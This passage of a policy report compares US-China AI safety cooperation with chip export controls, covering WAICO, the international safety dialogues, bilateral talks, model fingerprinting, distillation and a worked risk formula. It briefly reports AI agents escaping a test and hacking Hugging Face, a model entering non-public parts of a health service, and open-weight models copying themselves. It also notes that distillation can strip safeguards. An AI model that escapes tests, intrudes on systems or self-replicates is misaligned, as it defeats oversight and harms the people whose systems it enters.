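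Training people to use AI has some value for safety. An official in Vientiane who learns to process customs forms with a model will also learn how often it makes mistakes, but not how to check whether it would help someone grow a pathogen. Her ministry may come to rely on a model that nobody in Laos can test. If China reserved a tenth of its training places for testing, it would reach 500 people, far more than the Japanese and South Korean safety institutes employ, though a short course wouldn't make them evaluators.

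### Is WAICO a rival to the UN?

On one reading, China set up WAICO to write technical standards and make developing countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI. In her view, China's earlier attempts to found such organisations have not been particularly successful. She finds WAICO's offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining ground.

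WAICO can also be read as a supplement to the UN. It plans to offer training, computing power and data, which is close to what the Global Fund would pay for, so the two could share courses and centres. Its founding agreement also upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing, but these facts are weaker evidence because most international bodies invoke the Charter and a Secretary-General attends many ceremonies.

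According to Asia Society, Alvin Wang Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second is right about the actual work. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and help write evaluation standards instead of boycotting WAICO. This seems sensible, particularly for safety. A WAICO course on *anquan* could teach people to test whether a model assists cyberattacks, or to check its answers about Taiwan, and foreign participants would at least see which it taught. WAICO's first work programme should be more informative than its list of members.

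### What have scientists agreed?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers, who take part as individuals and cannot commit their governments. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and, from China, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who later helped build CnAISDA.

At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, participants urged leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, including bans on copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving their developers. In Venice that September, they called for international funds to support research on safety and on verification, which means checking whether claims about an AI system are true.

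The spending target has had no visible effect, as no leading developer has announced meeting it. The red lines have had more influence, at least on the terms people use. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves, and described this as crossing a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory later set its own red line for self-replication. In 2025 over 200 prominent figures, including AI researchers and former heads of state, asked the UN for binding red lines, according to DigiChina. But American testers were already checking models for self-replication in 2023, so Chinese researchers might well have started testing for it without the Beijing meeting.

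The effect of the call for verification research is easier to trace. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Venice meeting as a reason to examine verification as a subject for joint work. However, two of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, so the paper is better evidence that the organisers followed up their own idea than that they influenced anyone else.

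The Singapore Consensus came from an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 researchers from universities, companies and public bodies in 11 countries, including China and the United States. They agreed on a list of research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Nobody pledged money or staff. Singapore has since run joint tests that fit the list, but it was already testing models with foreign institutes before the meeting. A research funder inviting proposals on the listed problems would be better evidence that the list had an effect.

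The *International AI Safety Report* has had wider official participation. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, along with the European Union and the UN. Rival governments probably find it easier to stay involved because the report endorses no policy. The UN's scientific panel has a similar task. Shortly before the Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from frontier AI, in September 2026, the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The brief gave diplomats an account of the attack that no single government had written, though they could also have read about it in a newspaper.

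Ordinary co-authorship may spread more safety research than any of these projects. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position. Most American safety papers had no foreign author. The figures exclude 2023 onwards, when the field grew fastest.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

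American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks mainly as a way to manage security risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to see them as part of steadying the whole relationship, as with earlier climate talks. The Geneva meeting stalled, but in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

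China announced a new dialogue with the United States on AI after President Trump's visit in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that the United States at first issued no matching statement. By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead the American delegation, and China wanted technical rather than political talks (Quartz, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators are an unusual choice for discussing loss of control over AI, but they meet regularly.

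Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical official versions. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China writes "AI". In mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

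Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company in Hangzhou and starts breaking into hospital computers in Ohio. American officials see what looks like a Chinese attack. A call from Beijing within the hour, with information that helps defenders recognise the agent, could prevent retaliation. But the company first has to tell a regulator, the regulator has to find someone with the authority to call Washington, and that person has to admit that a Chinese company has lost control of its product. Without an agreed threshold for reporting such incidents, everyone in this chain has a reason to delay.

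The two governments could look for a threshold for warning each other by reviewing past incidents. Each could decide privately whether it would have wanted a warning about the Hugging Face attack, or about the OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. They could then compare answers. Asia Society reports that participants at a July session in Shanghai proposed common incident categories, a reporting format and thresholds. Their precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, two countries that expected to remain adversaries.

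Before the leaders' November meeting, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After that meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in her December column on the AI arms race. Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

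Neither China nor the United States has offered to slow down AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a worldwide slowdown, which China's foreign ministry dismissed in September as "fearmongering". Amodei also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible and to continue restricting chip exports. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

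The plan Beijing rejected would have fixed China in second place, so the rejection is weak evidence of how it would respond to equal limits. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume, since China's latest safety framework also covers AI that improves itself. A proposal for equal limits would also need a backer in Washington. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. At the Security Council that month, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

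### What can rivals safely study together?

Safety research can help a rival in ways its authors didn't intend. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in joint work:

- it may make frontier models more capable everywhere
- it may help one partner to catch up with the other
- it may reveal sensitive information, for example about weapons or power grids
- it may let a partner cause harm directly, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

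They then apply these tests to four areas of research.

| Area | Main danger | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors learn about chips or a data centre's security | Check only facts that both sides have agreed to reveal |
| Shared procedures | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies | Write down methods that everyone already knows |
| Infrastructure | A partner uses shared computers to build stronger models | Share testing software and limit access to computers |
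| Evaluation | Methods for drawing out a dangerous ability help a rival to develop it | Study how reliable tests are, or test for false and biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared procedures, where partners can work with facts they already know or have agreed to disclose. Evaluation is harder because a good test often depends on getting the best performance out of a model. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, made them better at many tasks, so a tester who shares such a technique may also be sharing a way to improve models. A scored test of virology skills would also let a weapons programme measure whether its model was getting better.

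One form of verification lets partners check a claim about a model without learning how to build it. For example, a Chinese developer might have a model tested and later say it is running the same version.

1. Before the test, the developer computes a fingerprint of the model's parameters. This is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one parameter.
2. The tester confirms that the model under test has this fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint with the result.
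3. After release, an inspector computes the fingerprint of the model on the developer's servers and compares the two.

A foreign government would learn whether the company had swapped the model, but not how the company trained it or whether the original test was any good. The inspector would need trustworthy access to the servers, and both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the software that computes the fingerprint. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

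Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from avoiding an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety methods are harder to share without also helping a rival build more capable models. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful.

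Bucknall and colleagues base their ratings on reasoning and historical parallels, not on a record of leaks from past AI projects. They also leave assessing the benefits of each area to later research, so a topic that is safe to share might bring little benefit.

Politics makes the choice of topic harder. Graylin found that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to appeal to Chinese regulators, and that there were better prospects for cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend similar topics. However, detailed tests are most sensitive on these topics, while much of the work on verification is safer to share but appeals less to officials.

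Countries could avoid some of this conflict by sharing the test procedure but not the dangerous material. British and Chinese testers could agree on how many attempts a model gets, whether they remove its safeguards first and how experts mark the answers. Each team would then write its own virology questions and keep them secret. The two sets of results wouldn't be exactly comparable, but each government would know what the other meant when it reported that a model had passed.

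## How does building safety capacity compare with controlling compute?

The United States is trying to keep the most powerful AI chips away from Chinese developers, even as American and Chinese officials discuss how to test AI models. These compute controls make every powerful model harder to train and run, while safety capacity is aimed only at the dangerous ones.

### How chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using American software and equipment. BIS therefore claims authority over such chips even if they never pass through the United States.

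Before exporting a chip, a seller checks whether its performance exceeds the limits BIS has set, where the chip is going, and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. If the rules require a licence, officials review the seller's application. They normally refuse it under a "presumption of denial", but it has a realistic chance of approval under case-by-case review.

BIS's main measure is total processing performance, roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

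Any limit on the performance of exported chips gives manufacturers a reason to design chips that fall just below it. By early 2025, they had legally shipped over a million such chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later, and the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended them again.

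| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, which caught chips designed to stay below the old ones |
| December 2024 | More controls on chip-making equipment and advanced memory |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
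| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of listed companies |
| January 2026 | Easier licences for some chips going to China |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The controls have loosened as well as tightened. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also restricted exports of some models' weights, but companies and allied governments protested, and it never took full effect. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) followed a dispute in which China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets.

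In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. This reopened a route for Nvidia to sell China its H200, which is older than Blackwell. An independent laboratory must check every shipment, and the bureau requires a list of remote users in China and several other countries. That month, Congress was considering limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that Washington was sending mixed signals.

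Chinese companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips abroad legally because the controls covered the movement of chips, not their use over the internet. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency had begun mapping how they did so after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The rule that followed took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for chips going to any data centre outside the United States that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under US arms embargoes.

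"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Suppose a Chinese company rents 200 B200s in Malaysia and 200 more in Thailand. Each site is below the limit, at 7.2 million. If the operator has linked the two sites so that they work as one, the total is 14.4 million and the supplier needs a licence.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts many American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department considers these countries unusually likely to let chips be diverted elsewhere.

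Chinese companies can still remotely use American chips in data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to those data centres isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, would let BIS close this large gap by treating remote access as an export.

### What the controls have done

Chinese developers need more chips than they can buy at home, and the chips they can buy are worse. Practitioners told Asia Society's visitors to the July 2026 World AI Conference that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. One rated them below the H100. To compensate, Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips so that they work as one computer. This is an expensive but workable way to train a large model, but it does less to reduce the cost of answering users' questions, which is how a company earns its money.

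Using Chinese chips also takes up engineers' time, because most AI software runs best on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and engineers have to adapt and retune a model for Huawei's hardware. Z.AI has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek uses Chinese chips to run V4 for its customers, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language news. Paul Triolo expected Moonshot to keep training its flagship models on Nvidia chips for as long as it could get thousands of them.

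Until November, companies could do this legally by renting abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives several examples:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.
- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.
- Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider.

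INF Tech's chips come to roughly seven times the new limit and Tencent's to 45 times. Tan points out that 2,300 chips are enough to adjust a frontier model but far too few to train one from scratch, so some rentals mattered more than others for frontier development.

Other chips reached China in breach of the rules. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that together draw over 1.5 gigawatts of power. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures.

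This mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are better evidence, because servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. Customs data still can't show which chips were inside, and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate also relies on private sources that outsiders can't check.

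Supply tightened sharply in November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that even before the new rule, Nvidia had set a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers at its cloud partners, and a rack of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, cost $2.8 million on the black market. After the rule, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Cloud business worth $12.58 billion has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary of SemiAnalysis's data (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to move training to China and serve customers from abroad.

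Scarcity has also encouraged developers to use chips more efficiently. Many Chinese models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few of the model's many sub-networks process each piece of text. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* probably overstates the controls' influence when it calls this design a direct response to them, because Google researchers were publishing on the method in 2017 and American companies also want to save money. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, the study behind the article, notes that Chinese developers faced another shock in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared a month after the first controls.

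It is harder to say how much the controls have delayed Chinese models. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months. But American companies also have more money and started earlier, so the controls may not explain the whole lead. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if Nvidia had sold freely to China since 2022.

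Alvin Wang Graylin concludes that the controls burden companies, which have not cleanly evaded them at the frontier. He expects further tightening to achieve less because companies now adapt routinely. He reached this view in July, when renting compute abroad was still legal, so the November rule will test it.

### Distillation

A company with too few chips can also learn from somebody else's model. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "adversarial distillation" for training on the outputs of superior American models to copy their abilities at a fraction of the cost. It works roughly as follows:

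1. The company writes or collects many prompts, such as difficult programming tasks.
2. It sends them to a stronger model through an ordinary paid account, or through many accounts to avoid attention.
3. It discards poor answers, for instance programs that fail their tests.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers.

This saves computing power because the stronger model has already done the compute-heavy search for solutions. Suppose a weaker model would need 60 attempts to solve a problem once. Training it by trial and error means running all 60, while a stronger model might supply a good solution in one or two. The company still needs a capable model to start with, and therefore many chips.

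Chip controls can't stop distillation, because only text crosses the border. American developers themselves have to detect and block the accounts used for it. Distillation can help a company follow the leaders closely, but it is a poor way to overtake them, since nobody can copy the answers of a model that its developer has not released.

Training a copy on a model's outputs can also separate the model's abilities from its safeguards. A company that wants a coding model will keep the original's working programs as training data and may discard its refusals. Testers in China would then have to examine the copy as a new model, however carefully the American developer had tested the original.

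### The two strategies side by side

| | Compute controls | Safety capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to impose, months or years to affect models | Weeks for one test, years to train experts |
| Target | Large-scale AI work of every kind | Particular dangerous abilities and behaviour |
| Reversibility | Governments can lift the rule, but the rival keeps its new chip industry | Funders can stop paying, but people keep their skills |
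| Cost | Lost sales, enforcement and retaliation | Salaries, computers and some risk of helping a rival |
| Consent | Allies and data-centre owners have to comply | The rival's government and developers have to allow it |
| Typical failure | Smuggling, renting and substitution | Findings that nobody has to act on |

Controls are quick to impose; the November rule took effect three days after BIS made it public. But chips a company already owns keep working, and 2026 guidance let legitimate data centres continue using theirs (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Timelines for safety capacity vary more. Concordia AI could test a DeepSeek model within months of its release, but a university needs years to train someone who can design such a test.

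The costs are hard to compare because different people pay them. The $12.58 billion in disrupted cloud business is over 1,200 times the average budget of the new AI governance institutes. But it is private revenue rather than public spending, and operators will recover some of it when they find other customers. The largest potential harm from controls is retaliation. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and American weapons manufacturers need them.

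Both strategies need consent, but from different people. China can't veto an American chip rule, but the rule depends on data-centre owners in Malaysia or Japan identifying their customers, who can hide behind shell companies or split their work among several sites. Tan notes that BIS already struggles to check where physical chips go. Building safety capacity in China needs the consent of the Chinese government, which controls foreign funding, and of developers, which control access to their models.

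Compute controls usually fail because restricted chips still reach buyers. Safety capacity usually fails because testers, like those in Asia's safety institutes, have no power to act on their findings. Either failure can be partial. Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones, and a developer may be embarrassed into fixing a fault even when the finding has no legal force.

### The case for compute controls

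Advocates of compute controls doubt that any Chinese safety team could restrain the Chinese state. Remler points to the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party. A developer could train its public model to refuse to help with any cyberattack and still have to give the security services a version that complies, but having fewer chips would limit both versions.

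This is the best argument for controls, because it concerns a danger that safety capacity can hardly reduce. Its weakness is that a government can decide who gets scarce chips. Triolo reports that Chinese officials already work with chipmakers to allocate advanced production. In a severe shortage, they would probably supply the army before civilian companies, which might then bear most of the delay.

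Controls can also buy time. American congressional projections put a Chinese equivalent of the H200 in 2028, and Chinese contacts told Graylin that usable domestic versions of the most advanced chip-printing machines were about five years away. Washington can also offer to relax controls in negotiations. It has already used much of its threat to cut cloud access suddenly, and Tan warns that it can use such a cut only once, because China would then prepare for the next one.

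Remler argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better. This reasoning supports testing at least as much as controls, and none of Remler's six recommendations is a new chip restriction. They include publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, running a classified testing programme and meeting monthly with allies. At the time of the study, in June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late.

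### The case for safety capacity

Supporters of capacity building expect AI models in China to gain dangerous abilities even with chip controls, so they argue that testing a model in Shanghai before release can prevent harm that chip controls would only delay. For instance, MiniMax had already trained M4 when it decided to restrict the model, so no chip rule could have led to that decision.

American testers also benefit from Chinese testing. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2, it used the developer's reported results as well as its own tests, so better testing at Z.AI would have given American officials better information. Chinese models can also help defenders abroad. Kristy Loke writes in Asia Society's report that defenders used GLM-5.2 against the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face after an American model refused to help.

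Sceptics reply that Beijing gives up little by cooperating and that cooperation could make censorship look more respectable. Graylin accepts much of this about China's motives, but argues that an arrangement should be judged by whether it improves on the present situation and lets each side check more than it can now. A shared set of safety tests could meet that standard even if China agreed to it for selfish reasons. Remler's objection is harder to answer, because shared tests of public models provide no information about the models the army uses.

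Pursuing both strategies can create friction in countries that the compute controls don't target. Singapore's safety institute has led joint tests with other countries, yet a Singaporean university that wants new Nvidia servers may now have to wait for an American licence. Indonesia and Brazil, which joined WAICO four months earlier, also need licences, and the new rule could make WAICO's offer of computing power more attractive. BIS could reduce the problem with little effort by quickly approving chips for public testing bodies.

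### Do scarce chips reduce safety testing?

Several people at Chinese developers told Graylin that American controls make AI less safe. They argued that a company short of resources is more likely to cut corners on safety, so Washington would let them have more computing power if it really cared about safety. They have an interest in saying so, because more chips would help them sell more products whether or not safety improved.

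The claim could still be true, but a rough calculation is evidence against its simplest version. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, which is 900,000 chip-days. Testing it on 200 chips for two weeks takes 2,800 chip-days, or about 0.3 per cent as much. These numbers are invented, and thorough tests of agents could take several times more compute, but a company with enough chips to train the model would still have enough to test it.

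The November rule also leaves room for testing. A data centre can provide Chinese customers with the equivalent of about 330 B200s before the new licence requirement applies. South Korea's safety institute has about 40 chips. A Chinese tester not subject to other restrictions could therefore rent several times as much computing power as the Korean institute owns, if the data centre had few other Chinese customers.

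Chip scarcity may do more harm by taking up people's time. Engineers who are busy making a model run on Huawei chips can't build safety tests, such as a simulated bank for an agent to attack. If the model is late, managers will be tempted to shorten testing, which is usually the last stage before release. University groups are also more vulnerable to scarcity than companies, because they can't outbid Alibaba for rented chips and shouldn't buy chips on the black market.

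If a shortage of chips were the main reason for poor testing, companies with more chips should disclose more. The evidence is mixed. SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6 per cent of Chinese models have a published safety result, China Economic Review reported, but that figure pools nine companies with very different chip supplies. Tencent fits the prediction, since it rented 15,000 B200s and later published an 81-page system card. ByteDance and Alibaba also trained on Nvidia chips abroad, but their recent safety steps were no more substantial than those of DeepSeek, which published a risk policy and paid for an outside test.

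Companies outside China give another reason to doubt the scarcity claim. Google and xAI have some of the world's largest supplies of AI chips, yet Concordia AI and Adam Gleave both rank their models as less safe than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so having plenty of chips is evidently not enough to make a company careful. Both rank Chinese models lower still, as we would expect if the claim were true, but weaker regulation of dangerous capabilities or less public pressure could produce the same result.

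The timing doesn't fit well either. At least seven of the nine leading Chinese developers took new safety steps between September and December 2026, while their access to chips was getting worse. Scarcity probably didn't cause those steps, and its full effect may not appear until after the February deadline. But other pressures, such as expected laws and alarming test results, evidently outweighed it.

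A better study would estimate each company's chips per model and compare them with an independent grade for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses a panel of outside reviewers, could supply the grades. A more direct test would be to offer Chinese evaluators free computing time for safety tests only. The provider would limit the hours and inspect the jobs, since the same chips could train models. The claim would look much stronger if developers sent models for testing and fixed what the evaluators found, and more like lobbying if they asked only for unrestricted chips.

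### A worked model with invented numbers

A simple formula helps to show when the two strategies add up and when they get in each other's way:

cumulative risk = h(1 − s)(T − d)

Here h is the yearly risk of a catastrophe from AI built abroad, s is the share of that risk that safety capacity removes, T is the number of years considered and d is the delay from controls, in years. The values below are invented for illustration. Suppose h is 2 per cent, T is five years, d is one year and s is 0.3.

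| Strategy | Calculation | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% × 5 | 10% |
| Controls alone | 2% × 4 | 8% |
| Capacity alone | 2% × 0.7 × 5 | 7% |
| Both, with no interference | 2% × 0.7 × 4 | 5.6% |
| Both, if controls cut s to 0.1 | 2% × 0.9 × 4 | 7.2% |

If the two strategies don't interfere with each other, using both is clearly best. But controls might make Chinese officials less willing to cooperate or leave developers less time for testing. If controls reduce s from 0.3 to 0.1, the combination is slightly worse than capacity alone. The break-even point is s = 0.125, where 2% × 0.875 × 4 equals the 7% for capacity alone. Controls would therefore do net harm only if they removed more than half of the benefit of safety capacity.

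That result depends on the length of the delay. If controls delayed the danger by more than a year and a half, they would be worth having even if they eliminated safety capacity, since 2% × 3.5 is also 7%. The assumed one-year delay is generous, because the whole American lead is probably shorter than that, and controls can explain only part of it unless China would otherwise be ahead. With a six-month delay, the break-even point rises to about 0.22, so controls would do net harm if they removed just over a quarter of the benefit of safety capacity.

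Other changes favour controls.

| Changed assumption | Controls alone | Capacity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 7% | 5.6% |
| Controls cause a delay of only six months | 9% | 7% | 6.3% |
| Capacity has no effect for two years | 8% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Capacity can't reduce half of the risk | 8% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

The last row represents Remler's argument. If half of the danger comes from deliberate use by the state, and safety teams can't affect that half, controls alone do better than capacity alone. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from accidents and criminals will get the opposite ranking from the same formula. Much of the disagreement between the two camps may therefore come from expecting different catastrophes.

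The model omits risk from American AI models, retaliation over rare earths, a greater chance of war over Taiwan, the medical and economic benefits that a delay postpones, and the possibility that joint safety work helps a rival build stronger AI models. It also treats yearly risk as constant, although the danger probably grows as AI models improve. It adds up yearly risks instead of compounding them, but this makes little difference at these levels (compounding turns 10 per cent into 9.6).

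The formula's most important omission is what happens after year five. It counts a delayed danger as an avoided one, but a model that compute controls prevent in 2031 may appear in 2032. A delay reduces risk permanently only if somebody uses the extra time, for instance to patch software the model could attack or to develop tests it can't recognise as tests.
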